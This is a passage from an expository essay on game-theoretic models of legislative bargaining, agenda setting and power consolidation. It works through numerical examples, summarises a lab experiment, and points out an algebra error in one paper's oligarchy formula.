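| $12, $10.50, $7.50 | C | usually B, sometimes A, $7 | $23 |
| $18, $9, $3 | A | C, $0.08 | $29.92 |
| $18, $9, $3 | B | C, $0.08 | $29.92 |
| $18, $9, $3 | C | B, $8.97 | $21.03 |

In the more equal division, C accepts $7, although a no vote would bring $7.50, because A's proposal leaves B with nothing. A player with no money will sell their vote for $0, so if C proposes next year, C can take the whole $30 instead of paying someone $7. That chance is worth more to C than the lost 50 cents. A's vote is also cheap for a player with $12 to defend, because A knows that the others will usually leave A out next year and that the $12 probably won't last.

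Suppose A did propose, and the division is now $23 for A, nothing for B and $7 for C. If A or C proposes next, that player takes everything with B's vote. B prefers this to the status quo because B gets nothing this year either way, but as the next proposer B could take $30 after a complete monopoly and only $23 after a no vote. If B proposes, B pays C $7 and keeps $23, which leaves the group in the same kind of position as before. So each year there is a two-thirds chance that somebody takes everything, and from then on every proposer does. From this start the first complete monopoly takes 2.5 years on average, which Kalandrakis shows is the longest expected wait from any start.

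From the less equal start, C gives up a claim to $3 for 8 cents, for the same reason. The more patient the players are, the less C's vote costs. It would cost $3 if they cared only about the current year, $1.90 if d were 0.5, and nothing if d were above about 0.91.

The starting division hardly matters for the players' total income. Before the year's proposer is known, and counting all future years at d = 0.9, A, B and C expect 33, 35 and 32 percent of the money from the less equal start, and 33, 33 and 34 percent from the more equal one. Even a player who begins with 60 percent of the prize expects no more than a third of the money overall.

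### More players, and players who propose more often

*Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) extends the result to any odd number of players from five up. A group of three can avoid a complete monopoly for a long time if the player with nothing happens to propose year after year. In larger groups, the proposer takes everything from the third year at the latest. With five players, the first proposer gives shares to at most two others, so at least two are left with nothing. If one of those two proposes next, they need to give a share to only one voter, which leaves three players with nothing. By the third year, every possible proposer can find two other players who have nothing and will vote yes without being given a share.

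The 2007 version also lets some players propose more often than others. In the long run, a player who makes 40 percent of the proposals gets 40 percent of the money. Every extra percentage point of proposal power therefore raises a player's long-run share, whereas in the single negotiation among three patient players, a player gained only if the chance of proposing was above one half.

Players who are more likely to propose may be willing to accept a smaller share in return for their votes. In one of Kalandrakis's examples with seven players and d = 0.9, two players each got 1/14 of the prize last year. One makes 20 percent of the proposals and will accept 13.5 percent of the prize, while the other makes about 7 percent of the proposals and holds out for 18.6 percent. Frequent proposers gain more from a division that leaves many voters poor, since they will probably be the ones making offers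 to those voters next year. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, frequent proposers hold out for more.

There are several reasons not to read this as a forecast for real legislatures:

- The equilibrium breaks down if players value a second $10 much less than the first, and it breaks down more easily in small groups. Most people would prefer a steady $10 to $30 in one year out of three. Kalandrakis's result doesn't settle how such a group would divide the money.
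- The same rules allow other equilibria. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, found Markov equilibria in which a majority coalition keeps supporting the same policy throughout the game, and Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found equilibria in a related game in which voters protect each other's shares.
- The result is about dividing money. Baron (1996) studied the same rules for policies on a single left-right scale, and there policy moves to the median member's position.

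Kalandrakis suggests that this danger is why legislatures often negotiate budgets against a fixed default, such as zero spending, rather than last year's budget. A fixed default stops one year's lopsided budget from making votes cheap the next year. But if the legislature considers only one proposal a year, a default of zero still lets that year's proposer take everything.

### When shares set votes as well

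In all of these games last year's winner has no better chance of proposing than before. Jeon's (2013) *Dynamic Models of Endogenous Political Power* lets the last division set the players' voting weights, their recognition probabilities (their chances of proposing), or both. If it sets both, a player who got 40 percent of the last prize might have 40 percent of the votes and a 40 percent chance of proposing. These models therefore contain both links of the feedback, from wealth to power and from power to wealth.

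| Chances to propose | Votes | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| fixed (Kalandrakis) | equal | a monopoly that changes hands |
| follow the last division (Jeon) | follow the last division | a lasting oligarchy of two with equal shares, if players are farsighted and the start isn't dictatorial |
| equal (Jeon) | follow the last division | a tyranny or an oligarchy, depending on foresight and the start |
| follow the last division (Jeon) | equal | a permanent tyrant |

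Jeon finds that when shares set both powers, sufficiently farsighted players never go from a non-dictatorship to a dictatorship. Two players end up with half of everything, and the same two stay in power.

The rules explain why such a pair can last. Suppose a proposal needs more than half of the weighted votes to pass, and the previous division stands if it fails. A and C each have $15 and half the votes, and B has nothing. Neither A nor C can pass a proposal alone. If A asks for $16, C votes no, because C would lose a dollar and A would gain a majority of the votes. B has no votes and never gets to propose, so B cannot break the deadlock.

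Under the same rules, a wider balance is hard to keep. If three players each have $10 and a third of the votes, any one of them can offer another an even split of the whole prize. Both gain $5 a year, and the third player can't stop them.

Now suppose the players start with $12, $10.50 and $7.50, so that any two have a majority but no one has a majority alone. An even split between A and C would pass, since A would gain $3 and C would gain $7.50. A would prefer more than half, and whether C agrees to that depends on C's patience. If A proposes to keep $16 and give C $14, C gains $6.50 this year, but A gets 53 percent of the votes and will take everything the next time A gets to propose. Suppose that refusing gives C an even chance of joining a lasting equal partnership from next year, and otherwise nothing after this year. If C is patient (d = 0.9), the deal is worth about $24 to C over all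 years and refusing is worth $75, so C refuses. If C is less patient (d = 0.5), the deal is worth about $18 and refusing is worth $15, so C accepts and A becomes a dictator. These figures rest on a simplified guess about what follows a refusal, but they show how foresight can prevent a tyranny while still allowing two players to form an oligarchy.

The outcome is different when A, B and C start with $18, $9 and $3. A has 60 percent of the votes, so A can pass any proposal alone and block any from B or C. A takes the whole $30 the first time A proposes, which has a 60 percent chance of happening each year and about a 94 percent chance within three years. After that, A has all the votes and makes all the proposals. Being patient doesn't help B and C, because A never needs their votes.

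*Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* reaches a similar conclusion about a weaker advantage. If one member of a committee has a permanent veto and each division becomes the status quo for the next round, that member eventually gets nearly everything, whatever the starting division. Greater patience among the others, or fewer chances for the veto player to propose, slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

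Jeon and Hwang (2022), *The emergence and persistence of oligarchy*, is the published version of Jeon's argument. In its model, the last division sets the status quo, the chances to propose and the voting weights. If players don't discount the future, one or two of them end up with all the power, depending on the starting point. Players with relatively equal shares prevent tyranny, but a two-player oligarchy still emerges and persists. The results are the same with discounting, as long as the players' shares are not too small. This condition is probably needed because an impatient player with almost nothing can be tempted with a modest sum to help a richer one get more than half of the votes.

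When shares set only the votes and everyone keeps an equal chance to propose, Jeon finds that either a tyranny or an oligarchy can result. If A and C have $15 each and B has nothing, B still makes a third of the proposals. But B has no votes, and each proposal needs the consent of both A and C, who already have everything, so B gains nothing by proposing. From the starting shares of $18, $9 and $3, equal chances to propose only delay A's use of its majority of the votes. A waits three years on average for its chance to propose, compared with less than two years when it proposes 60 percent of the time.

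### Why equal votes fail to protect the rest

In Jeon's remaining case, players with more resources propose more often but everyone keeps one vote, and the result is a permanent tyrant. This case looks the most democratic, and it most resembles modern democracies, where money can buy influence over the agenda but can't take away anyone's vote. Of the three results, it is also the only one Jeon summarizes without a condition on the players' foresight or the starting division.

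The oligarchy of two does not last under equal votes. A and C have $15 each and B has nothing, but B now has a full vote. Half of the time A proposes, and asks for all $30. C votes no. B has no share and no chance of ever proposing, so B loses nothing by voting yes. If B insisted on a cent, A could pay it. A therefore wins by two votes to one, and from the next year A makes every proposal. If B had no vote, C could have stopped A, so equal votes make the balance between A and C depend on B, who has nothing to lose.

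After that the other votes have no effect, because the others can only accept or reject proposals, only the tyrant makes them, and rejecting one leaves the tyrant with everything from last year.

The path from the two starting divisions is easy to compute if players care only about the current year, so that a vote costs exactly what its owner got last year. From $12, $10.50 and $7.50:

1. A proposes with a 40 percent chance, B with 35 percent and C with 25 percent.
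2. If A proposes, A pays C $7.50 and keeps $22.50. B gets nothing.
3. The next year A has a 75 percent chance of proposing, C has 25 percent and B has none. Whoever proposes takes the $30 with B's vote.
4. From then on the winner always proposes.

If B or C proposes first, the steps are similar, so a permanent tyrant always appears by the second year. A has a 30 percent chance of becoming the tyrant, and B and C have 35 percent each. A's larger share is a disadvantage at this stage because it makes A's vote the most expensive, so nobody buys it and A is eliminated as soon as anyone else proposes. If A, B and C start with $18, $9 and $3, their chances are 54, 30 and 16 percent, so starting with 60 percent of the wealth is an advantage but doesn't guarantee that A becomes the tyrant.

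Foresight doesn't protect voters, even when the agenda setter starts with nothing. In the 1970s the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that someone who makes every proposal can lead short-sighted voters step by step to the setter's preferred outcome. Kalandrakis proved in 2007 that when players divide money, there is an equilibrium in which a player who always proposes takes everything from the second year on, even though the voters are farsighted.

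One of the paper's examples has five players, of whom only A ever proposes. The prize is $30 and d = 0.9. A starts with nothing and the other four have $7.50 each. A needs two votes besides A's own, so A offers $13.64 to each of two players picked at random and keeps $2.73. A player who refuses gets $7.50 this year and has an even chance of a $13.64 offer next year, which is worth $6.14 today. These add up to $13.64, so both accept. The other two players now have nothing, and from the next year on they vote for A's proposals without being paid, so A keeps the full $30 each year.

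A sole agenda setter who can make several proposals in one session doesn't have to pay for any votes. An appendix to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* describes how this works. Suppose five voters have $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and the setter has no vote. The setter first takes the shares of the two richest voters, which costs the other three nothing. The next proposal takes the $6 and the $4. The two voters who have already lost everything and the poorest voter lose nothing from this, and together they make a majority. The last proposal takes the remaining $2.

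Voters who foresee all three proposals still have no reason to reject the first, because four of the five end up with nothing either way. If they reject it, the setter can use the remaining two proposals to take everything from everyone but the poorest.

A tyranny in Jeon's model is permanent because a player with no wealth has no chance of proposing. Real political systems usually leave the poor some chance, for example through elections, strikes or the courts. Suppose each of three players, A, B and C, always has at least a 5 percent chance to propose, and last year's shares determine the remaining 85 percent. If A holds everything, A proposes 90 percent of the time. But if B gets a turn, C has no more reason to protect A than to help B, and B takes over with C's vote. Each reign would last ten years on average, or fifty if the minimum chance were 1 percent. So even a small guaranteed chance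 to propose turns a permanent tyranny into a long monopoly that changes hands, although one player still takes everything at any given time.

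## Agenda setters who need a majority behind them

In Jeon's model with equal votes, a player becomes a permanent tyrant with the help of a voter who has nothing left to lose. Voters who foresee this could refuse to let a proposer leave anyone with nothing, which would make the right to propose worth much less to whoever buys it. The models below examine the most favourable case for a proposer, in which one player, the agenda setter, makes every proposal and the others can only vote.

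### Why voters protect each other

Diermeier and Fong studied an agenda setter who can reopen a decision at any time. In their example, A, B and C share $10 a year in whole dollars, starting with $3, $3 and $4. Any two votes make a majority, only A ever proposes, and a division stays in force until a majority replaces it. Indifferent players vote yes.

If the group could decide only once, A would leave B's $3 alone, take C's $4 and end up with $7. If A can reopen the decision, B refuses this proposal, because once C had nothing left to lose, A could use C's vote to take B's $3 and end up with all $10. The most A can get in that case is $4, with $3 each for B and C. If A then asked for another of C's dollars, B would refuse again, because C would then settle for $2 and A could use C's vote to cut B to $2 as well.

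In this three-player game, A can never gain more than the difference between the two voters' starting shares, which is $1 here. If B and C start with $5 each and A starts with nothing, A never gets anything despite making every proposal, whereas A would get $5 if the decision were final.

So the setter would be better off without the power to reopen decisions. Diermeier and Fong infer that setters are stronger on decisions that nobody can undo, such as an invasion, than on taxes or benefits. They also apply the argument to autocrats who need the support of a political elite, whose members have reason to defend each other's privileges. These are implications of the model, not findings from data.

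The protection survives a small chance that someone else replaces A as setter before the next proposal. But if B had a good chance of proposing next, B might gain from C's poverty, as proposers do in Kalandrakis's game. Spreading the right to propose more widely can therefore weaken the voters' reason to defend each other.

### Five players, one with a veto

*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin 2017) extends the argument to larger groups and to players with a veto. In its main example, five players hold ten indivisible units, divided (1, 2, 3, 4; 0). Player 5, who holds none, makes all the proposals and can veto any change. A proposal needs three votes, including player 5's.

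If the group decides only once, player 5 buys the two cheapest votes by leaving players 1 and 2 with what they have, and takes everything from players 3 and 4. The result is (1, 2, 0, 0; 7).

If the first proposal passes and player 5 can propose again, players 3 and 4 will vote for anything, and the next division is (0, 0, 0, 0; 10). Players 1 and 2 foresee this and vote against the first proposal, so the two poorest voters protect the property of the two richest.

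To find out where the group does settle, it helps to work up from the division that player 5 likes best. Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2013), in *Endogenous Property Rights*, an earlier version of the paper, do this with 15 units. With ten units the steps are:

1. (0, 0, 0, 0; 10) lasts, because player 5 vetoes any change.
2. (1, 1, 0, 0; 8) does not last. The two players with nothing vote with player 5 to take the rest.
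3. (1, 1, 1, 0; 7) lasts. If player 5 took a unit from one of the three holders, the group would be back at step 2 and the other two would soon lose theirs. All three vote no, which leaves player 5 with only one other vote.
4. (1, 1, 1, 1; 6) does not last. Player 5 can take one player's unit with the votes of the other three, who know that the taking will stop at step 3.

In general, a division lasts only if three of the four voters hold equal amounts and the fourth has nothing. From (1, 2, 3, 4; 0), the group can therefore end up at (3, 3, 3, 0; 1), (2, 2, 2, 0; 4) or (2, 2, 0, 2; 4). Player 5 can't get more than 4 units, since a division with one unit for each of three voters would make players 2, 3 and 4 worse off. Whether player 5 gets 4 units or only 1 depends on what the voters expect. If players 1, 2 and 3 expect three units each after a no vote, they reject two.

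The majority requirement cuts player 5's holding from everything to at most 40 percent, but one voter still always ends up with nothing. In two of the three outcomes, that voter is the player who started out richest.

### Safeguards that backfire

The number of voters who protect each other depends on how many no votes it takes to stop a proposal. If a proposal needs three of five votes to pass, three voters have to protect each other. If it needs four, two are enough, and the voters form pairs with equal holdings. In that case, the group moves from (1, 2, 3, 4; 0) to (1, 3, 3, 1; 2), where players 2 and 3 are the richer pair and players 1 and 4 the poorer one.

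Changing the rules can therefore break up a group that was protecting its members. Suppose the division is (3, 3, 3, 0; 1) and three votes are still enough, but player 1 now gets a veto too. Player 1 no longer needs players 2 and 3 for protection, and can join player 5 and player 4, who has nothing, in taking from them. The new division could be (4, 1, 1, 1; 3), or the two veto players could split all ten units.

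Requiring four votes instead of three has a similar effect. Players 1 and 2 can now block proposals without player 3's help, so they have no reason to defend player 3, and the group may move to (3, 3, 0, 0; 4). Diermeier and colleagues prove that adding a veto player or raising the required majority almost always leads to some redistribution like this. The new veto player is still better protected than before, but a constitutional change meant to restrain a powerful player can remove other players' reason to restrain that player.

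### When the protection fails

Voters must be patient, and the money must come in units that aren't too small. Diermeier and Fong call indivisible units critical to their results. Suppose B and C each have $3, and A offers B some of C's money for one year, after which A will cut B and C to slightly below $3 each. With whole dollars, B would lose at least $1 every year after that, so a patient B refuses. If the permanent cut could be a hundredth of a cent, B would gain more from the one good year than it lost afterward, and A could do this again many times. In Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin's proof, the discount factor, which measures patience, must exceed 0.917 when there are ten units and 0.999 when there are a thousand.

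This may be one reason the veto player can end up with nearly all of the dollar being divided in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*. If the players are impatient enough, no other division lasts.

Expectations can also remove this protection. Voters who face Kalandrakis's lone proposer sell their votes because they expect others to sell next year anyway. Diermeier and Fong acknowledge that their game has equilibria of this type, in which the setter makes random proposals and gets everything in the long run. They argue that these equilibria would disappear if a majority first had to agree to put the question on the agenda. This suggests that voters are much safer if they control whether a question comes up, even if they never write a proposal.

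### A known last round

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a lone setter. Here too, the setter can revise each decision after seeing the previous vote, and voters look ahead. But the number of rounds is limited and known, and only the division in force after the last round counts.

In Diermeier and Fong's example, A, B and C again start with $3, $3 and $4, but A can make exactly two proposals. If the first fails, A's second proposal is the same as in a single decision, leaving B with $3 and C with nothing. B can safely accept it because A has no later chance to take more. C can foresee this, so if A proposes $7, $3 and $0 in the first round, C knows that the result will be nothing for C whether it passes or not, and votes yes. In the last round, A then takes B's $3 with C's vote.

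| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $7 | $3 | $0 |
| Two or more, with a known last round | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| No last round | $4 | $3 | $3 |

Without a last round, nobody believes A will stop at $7. A deadline makes that promise believable to B, so C no longer has a reason to resist. The two models also differ in that Diermeier and Fong's players are paid every year, but this isn't what reverses the result. Ali and colleagues point out that in Anesi and Seidmann (2014) only the final policy counts, as in their own model, but there is no last round, and the outcomes match Diermeier and Fong's when there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two of them.

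When the group is dividing money, three rounds are enough for the setter to take everything under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority, however many voters there are. If 90 of 100 voters must agree, ten rounds are enough. The deadline doesn't have to be known from the start. Under majority rule, it only has to become known three rounds before the end. None of this holds if any voter has a veto.

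The result also holds for choices that don't involve money. One of Ali and colleagues' examples has four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the group starts at z. All three voters prefer z to w, yet the setter gets w in three rounds. In the first round the setter proposes y, and voters know that accepting it will lead to w and rejecting it will lead to x. Two of the three like x even less than w, so they vote yes. If there were no last round, the group would stop at y.

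For every policy except the setter's favourite, the setter needs another that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition always holds when the group is dividing money. It usually fails when the group is deciding a single left-right question, because the setter can't improve on any policy between the median voter's favourite and the setter's own. The setter can get around this by bundling that question with others, or with money for the voters' districts. In equilibrium the setter never hands over the money, because being able to offer it is enough.

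Whether real politics has a last round is partly a matter of interpretation. A budget for a given year has one. A permanent law can be changed in any later year, which seems closer to Diermeier and Fong's model. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper, treats even a permanent law as a set of separate decisions about each future year, each with its own deadline. It mentions the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which were due to end in 2010 until Congress extended them. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the chance to revisit the cuts had been critical to her support for them.

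I find this reading more convincing for laws with an expiry date than for laws that continue without one, where legislators rarely negotiate about a single distant year. But a setter doesn't have to wait for a natural deadline, and Ali and colleagues note that a setter gains from inventing excuses for one. Control over the timetable may therefore be worth as much to a wealthy buyer as the right to propose.

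### A committee that can keep its setter

So far the setter's position has been secure. *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020) lets a majority decide whether the setter stays, and compares theory with the behaviour of 105 undergraduates at New York University. Groups of three repeatedly divided a budget of 200 tokens, worth $20. After each budget, the game had a 30 percent chance of ending. If a proposal failed, the budget shrank by a fifth and a random draw picked a new setter. Before each proposal, members could send messages to the whole group or to one other member.

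In one version, a random draw picked the setter for every budget. In the other, the group voted after each successful proposal on whether to keep the setter, who needed two of the three votes. If the setter lost, a random draw picked the next one.

The Markov equilibrium is the same in both versions. The setter keeps 147 tokens and gives one partner 53 and the third member nothing. The group then always votes the setter out, because keeping the setter gives each of the other members an even chance of being the next partner. That chance is worth about 27 tokens, while a new draw is worth 67.

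The students behaved very differently. The table covers the first four budgets of each game, after the students had played at least four earlier games.

| | Group can keep its setter | Setter drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Same setter for all four budgets | 91.7% of groups | 8.8% of groups |
| First setter's average earnings | 355 tokens | 265 tokens |
| Successful first proposals that gave shares to two members | 57.8% | 27.9% |
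| Successful first proposals that gave shares to all three | 41.8% | 72.1% |

Setters who kept their position received 355 tokens over four budgets, about 44 percent of the total. That is about 89 tokens per budget, more than an equal share but far less than the predicted 147. Only 0.3 percent of the proposals in these groups gave everything to one person. When two members shared the budget, they split it about equally in 56 percent of cases.

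The partnerships were also stable. A setter who shared with one partner and stayed in office chose the same partner for the next budget 89.6 percent of the time, and the partner's share usually didn't change. Average earnings per budget clustered around 0, 67 and 100 tokens. In many groups, then, two members repeatedly took half each and the third got nothing, which resembles the lasting two-player oligarchy in Jeon's model.

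The need for a majority limited what the setter could take, but it didn't protect the third member, C. This is consistent with Diermeier and Fong's argument, because the experiment removed B's reason to protect C. Each budget started afresh, so leaving C with nothing in one budget didn't make C's vote cheaper in the next, and B lost nothing by allowing it.

Messages seem to have helped groups choose between partnership and equality. One student wrote, "ok wanna 100/100 every time?" When students privately asked for a share for themselves or a pair, the setter was 48 percentage points more likely to share with only one partner at the start of a game. When students publicly appealed to fairness, the setter was 23 points less likely to do so. But students chose what to write, so the messages may partly reflect what they already intended to do.

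They also remembered how others had treated them. When the setter was drawn at random and the position went to a member who had been left out, that member left out the previous setter in 83 percent of the two-person divisions. The Markov assumption rules this out. Without it, almost any division can again be an equilibrium among patient players, and Agranov and colleagues show that the players only need to remember who last broke an agreement. The researchers tried adding risk aversion, a concern for fairness and unequal strategies to the Markov model, but none of these explained the results well. The data are good evidence against the Markov prediction in repeated games, but they don't support a single replacement, because similar groups settled on very different divisions.

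The experiment provides much less evidence about wealth. Every member had one vote and an equal chance in each random draw, whatever they had earned before. Students couldn't spend their tokens on votes or on a better chance of proposing, so power could bring wealth, but not the reverse. A setter who had earned 355 tokens was in no stronger position than one who had earned 100, except through a partner's loyalty. Setters also couldn't abolish the vote on whether to keep them, which a rich incumbent might try to do first.

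Four budgets of $20 are also too few to show whether a partnership would last for decades, or whether the excluded member would eventually make one of the partners a better offer.

The experiment does show that a setter can stay in office without any advantage in money. Agranov and colleagues compare this with the United States House of Representatives, which had changed its Speaker only 63 times since 1789, at most 25 of them because the Speaker lost the party's support. Long tenures are therefore weak evidence that wealth keeps people in power, since a stable coalition can produce them on its own.

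## Competition for power as the number of players grows

Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* models two or more players who build up power through lobbying, campaign donations, connections or weapons, for example, and use it in conflicts over public money or favourable policies. Unlike the bargaining models, it leaves out proposals and votes. Its main result is that a small group can stay equal, but equality among powerful players always breaks down in a large one.

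### How players build and lose power

Each of N families holds a stock of power, x, which can't go below zero or above a cap. In every period:

1. A new member inherits the family's stock, and some of it decays.
2. The member chooses how fast to rebuild it. Costs are convex, which means that adding power twice as fast costs more than twice as much.
3. Society hands out a prize of size 1, and a single player wins it.
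4. The winner consumes the prize, and the next generation takes over.

Each member cares only about their own payoff. The periods are very short, so power changes smoothly. Papazyan notes that the results would be the same if the players first tried to agree on a peaceful split and fought only when that failed.

A player's chance of winning is

e^(λx) / (the sum of e^(λx) over all players),

where λ measures how much power matters. If λ is 0, the conflict is a fair lottery, and if λ is extremely large, the strongest player always wins. Only the gaps between players count. With λ = 4, a player with 0.4 units wins against a single rival with 0.2 units 69 percent of the time, and so does a player with 0.9 against a rival with 0.7. A player with no power still has a small chance.

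If p is a player's chance of winning, a little more power is worth λp(1 − p) per unit. This value is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the player almost always wins or almost always loses. Players add power at the rate where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth.

In Papazyan's simulations of different group sizes, λ is 4, the cap is 1, and each player's stock of power decays by 0.1 per unit of time. Adding power at rate I costs 1.5I², and players with less than 0.5 units also pay a surcharge on each unit they add, which is highest for those with nothing. Players must add power at a rate of 0.1 to keep their stock constant. At that rate, the cost of adding another unit, called the marginal upkeep cost, is 0.30 for players with at least 0.5 units and 1.05 for those near zero. A player's power grows if 4p(1 − p) is above this cost and shrinks if it is below.

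### Racing and giving up

Closely matched players push each other to invest, because each has a lot to gain from a small lead. The convex costs keep any of them from suddenly pulling ahead, so they all become more powerful while their chances of winning hardly change. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

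Players who fall far behind give up, which is known as the discouragement effect. A little more power barely changes their chances, so they invest less, fall further behind and eventually let their power decay completely. The leader then has less incentive to invest too, because it has no competitors left.

The simulation values imply the following results for three players, A, B and C, from three starting points. The last two are the earlier 40/35/25 and 60/30/10 divisions, now treated as stocks of power.

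| Starting power (A, B, C) | Final power (A, B, C) | Final chances of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 1, 1, 1 | a third each |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0 | almost half each for A and B, 1 percent for C |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0, 0 | 92 percent for A, 4 percent each for B and C |

In the second case, all three players gain power at first, but A gains it about fourteen times as fast as C. As A and B gain more power than C, C's chance of winning falls from 23 percent to below 10, and C stops investing. A and B then race each other to the cap. This two-player oligarchy resembles the one in Jeon and Hwang's bargaining model, although this model has no voting.

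In the third case, C gives up immediately and B soon afterwards. A's power climbs to about 0.86 and then falls back to 0.78, because A doesn't need that much to stay ahead of two players with nothing.

Papazyan proves that every stable outcome takes one of four forms: all players have maximum power, all have none, a few have the maximum and the rest none, or one has some power and the rest none. Two players with different amounts of power, both between zero and the maximum, can't both stay where they are, because the stronger one has more reason to invest and its costs are no higher.

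### The narrow corridor

The model extends one by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who studied a contest between two players, the state (or its elites) and civil society. As Papazyan describes it, if the two start closely matched, their race makes both strong and power stays balanced. If one starts too far ahead, the other gives up and a dictatorship follows. Acemoglu and Robinson call the set of balanced starting points the "narrow corridor". One of their main conclusions is that the strongest states are those that have to keep competing with their societies, because a dictator has no rival and lets its power decline. Papazyan's simulation values give the same result for two players, with each holding 1 unit of power under equality and a dictator holding only 0.60.

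In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, players who already have a lot of power can add to it with less investment. In a contest between two players, a dictatorship can last only if the dictator has an advantage of this kind. If A wins 92 percent of the time and B wins 8 percent, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so without that advantage B has as much reason to build power as A has to keep it.

According to *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024), an earlier version of the paper, no such advantage is necessary when there are more than two players. A dictator has to worry about the combined chances of everyone else taking power, while each of the others gains only from their own small chance. So the dictator has more reason to keep investing than any one of them has to start.

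### Why equality fails in larger groups

If N players have equal power, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and the marginal value of power is λ(N − 1)/N². With λ = 4, this value is 1 for two players, 0.64 for five and 0.36 for ten. Equality at the cap lasts only while this value exceeds the marginal upkeep cost of 0.30. Twelve equal players maintain their power because the value is 0.306, but with thirteen it falls to 0.284 and they let their power decay.

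When a few equal players compete, they all invest in power, but with many players investing becomes pointless because a little more power barely changes each player's chance of losing. With thirteen equal players, that chance is 92 percent.

As the number of players grows, the corridor narrows long before it closes. The table shows the least power from which a player who has fallen behind still catches up when all the others are at the cap. It also shows the power a dictator would hold in a group of the same size.

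| Players | Value of a little more power among equals | Least power from which a straggler catches up | Dictator's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 1 (the cap) |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.28 | none | 1 |

With two players, one who has less than half of the rival's power can still recover, but with twelve, falling 1 percent behind is enough to drop out permanently.

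Papazyan also simulated what share of all possible starting points leads to each regime, for groups of 2 to 10 players. At each size, equality at the cap and dictatorship are both stable, as are oligarchies of every possible size when there are at least three players, so the starting point decides which regime emerges. Equality gets harder to reach as the group grows within this range, but equality at the cap becomes impossible only at 13 players, a size the simulation doesn't cover.

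The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to the marginal upkeep cost, here 4/0.30 ≈ 13.3. Equality at the cap is stable if N + 1 + 1/(N − 1) is below this ratio, so the largest stable equal group has roughly one or two fewer members than the ratio. Doubling λ or halving the marginal upkeep cost would raise the limit from 12 players to 25.

This means that making power more effective can protect equality. Papazyan similarly argues that removing limits on power, which he compares with the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision on political spending, could help equality if it made a high level of power cheaper to maintain. But this works only in societies that are already close to equal. In unequal ones, making power more effective helps the leaders pull away faster.

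### Dictators and the powerless

A dictator's power grows with the size of the group. Each powerless player has a small chance of winning, and these chances add up, so the dictator needs more power to stay ahead. With the simulation values and no cap, each doubling of the number of powerless players adds about 0.17 units to the dictator's stock of power, which would be 2.3 with a thousand players and 4.1 with a million. The dictator wins 92 percent of the time in either case.

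If the cap stays at 1, enough powerless players overwhelm any dictator, as Papazyan (2023) points out in *Power, Sabotage, and Misdirection*. With the simulation values, a dictatorship lasts with at most 614 players. Beyond that size, oligarchies fail too, and every player gives up, whatever the starting point. Everyone ends up with no power, and a random player wins the prize each time.

Papazyan therefore lets the cap grow without limit in the main result about large societies, and calls the limit artificial. Without a cap, dictatorships and small oligarchies are stable in a group of any size. A society in which nobody has any power is also stable. With the simulation values, this holds from N = 4 upward, and the powerless society becomes more secure as the group grows. Even with no rival, someone facing 999 powerless players would find it worth staying powerful only if they started with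 more than 1.12 units. Someone facing 999,999 would need more than 2.8.

Powerless equality is an exception to the claim that power in large societies must fall into the hands of a few. The 2024 version acknowledges in a footnote that it can last at any size, but treats it as a trivial case of the model. That seems too dismissive, since a society in which nobody can buy influence and everyone has the same chance of getting their way is close to what many people mean by political equality. A better reason to set the case aside is that real societies rarely start there, because somebody already controls an army, a party or a fortune. So the model is more convincing as an explanation of why large societies with powerful people in them don't become equal than as proof that large societies must produce such people.

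### How many oligarchs can last

Papazyan gives a formula for the largest oligarchy that can survive in an arbitrarily large society. If c is the marginal upkeep cost of a very large stock of power, the formula is

(λ + √(λ(λ − c))) / c, rounded down.

With λ = 4 and c = 0.30, this gives 26 oligarchs. But it doesn't match the paper's own condition for a stable oligarchy, which requires each oligarch to gain more from a little extra power than that power costs to maintain.

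To see what that condition implies, suppose k oligarchs have equal and very large amounts of power. The powerless players' combined chance of winning is then close to zero, however many of them there are, so each oligarch wins with a chance of 1/k. A little more power is worth λ(k − 1)/k², and the oligarchy lasts only if this is more than c. For 26 oligarchs it is 0.148, about half the upkeep cost, so they would all let their power decay. Solving the condition for k gives a limit of

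(λ + √(λ(λ − 4c))) / (2c),

which is 12.2 with the simulation values. The largest stable oligarchy therefore has 12 members.

The difference seems to come from an algebra error in the appendix, where the solution to a quadratic inequality omits a 4 under the square root and a 2 in the denominator. The 2023 version has the same error. The appendix also correctly states that no oligarchy is stable if λ is below 4c, which contradicts the published formula.

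The corrected limit on the size of an oligarchy is the same as the limit on the size of an equal society, because oligarchs who can ignore everyone else are in the same position as an equal society of the same size. This slightly strengthens Papazyan's qualitative result. If a society is too large for everyone to be powerful, its ruling group can't be larger than the largest society that can stay equal.

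If the cap is 1, the number of outsiders still matters. Twelve oligarchs are stable only in groups of up to 25 players, while two are stable in groups of up to 561. With more outsiders, the oligarchs' chances fall too low for them to keep investing.

### Will the trend correct itself?

Papazyan concludes that the current trends towards authoritarianism and oligarchy "will not self-correct". This follows partly from the paper's assumption that nobody intervenes from outside the game. In the 2024 version, Papazyan also warns against a fatalistic reading. A shock can move a society from one regime to another, although a society deep inside one regime needs a larger one. The shock could be a revolution, a war or a new tax law, and the model doesn't predict how often shocks happen.

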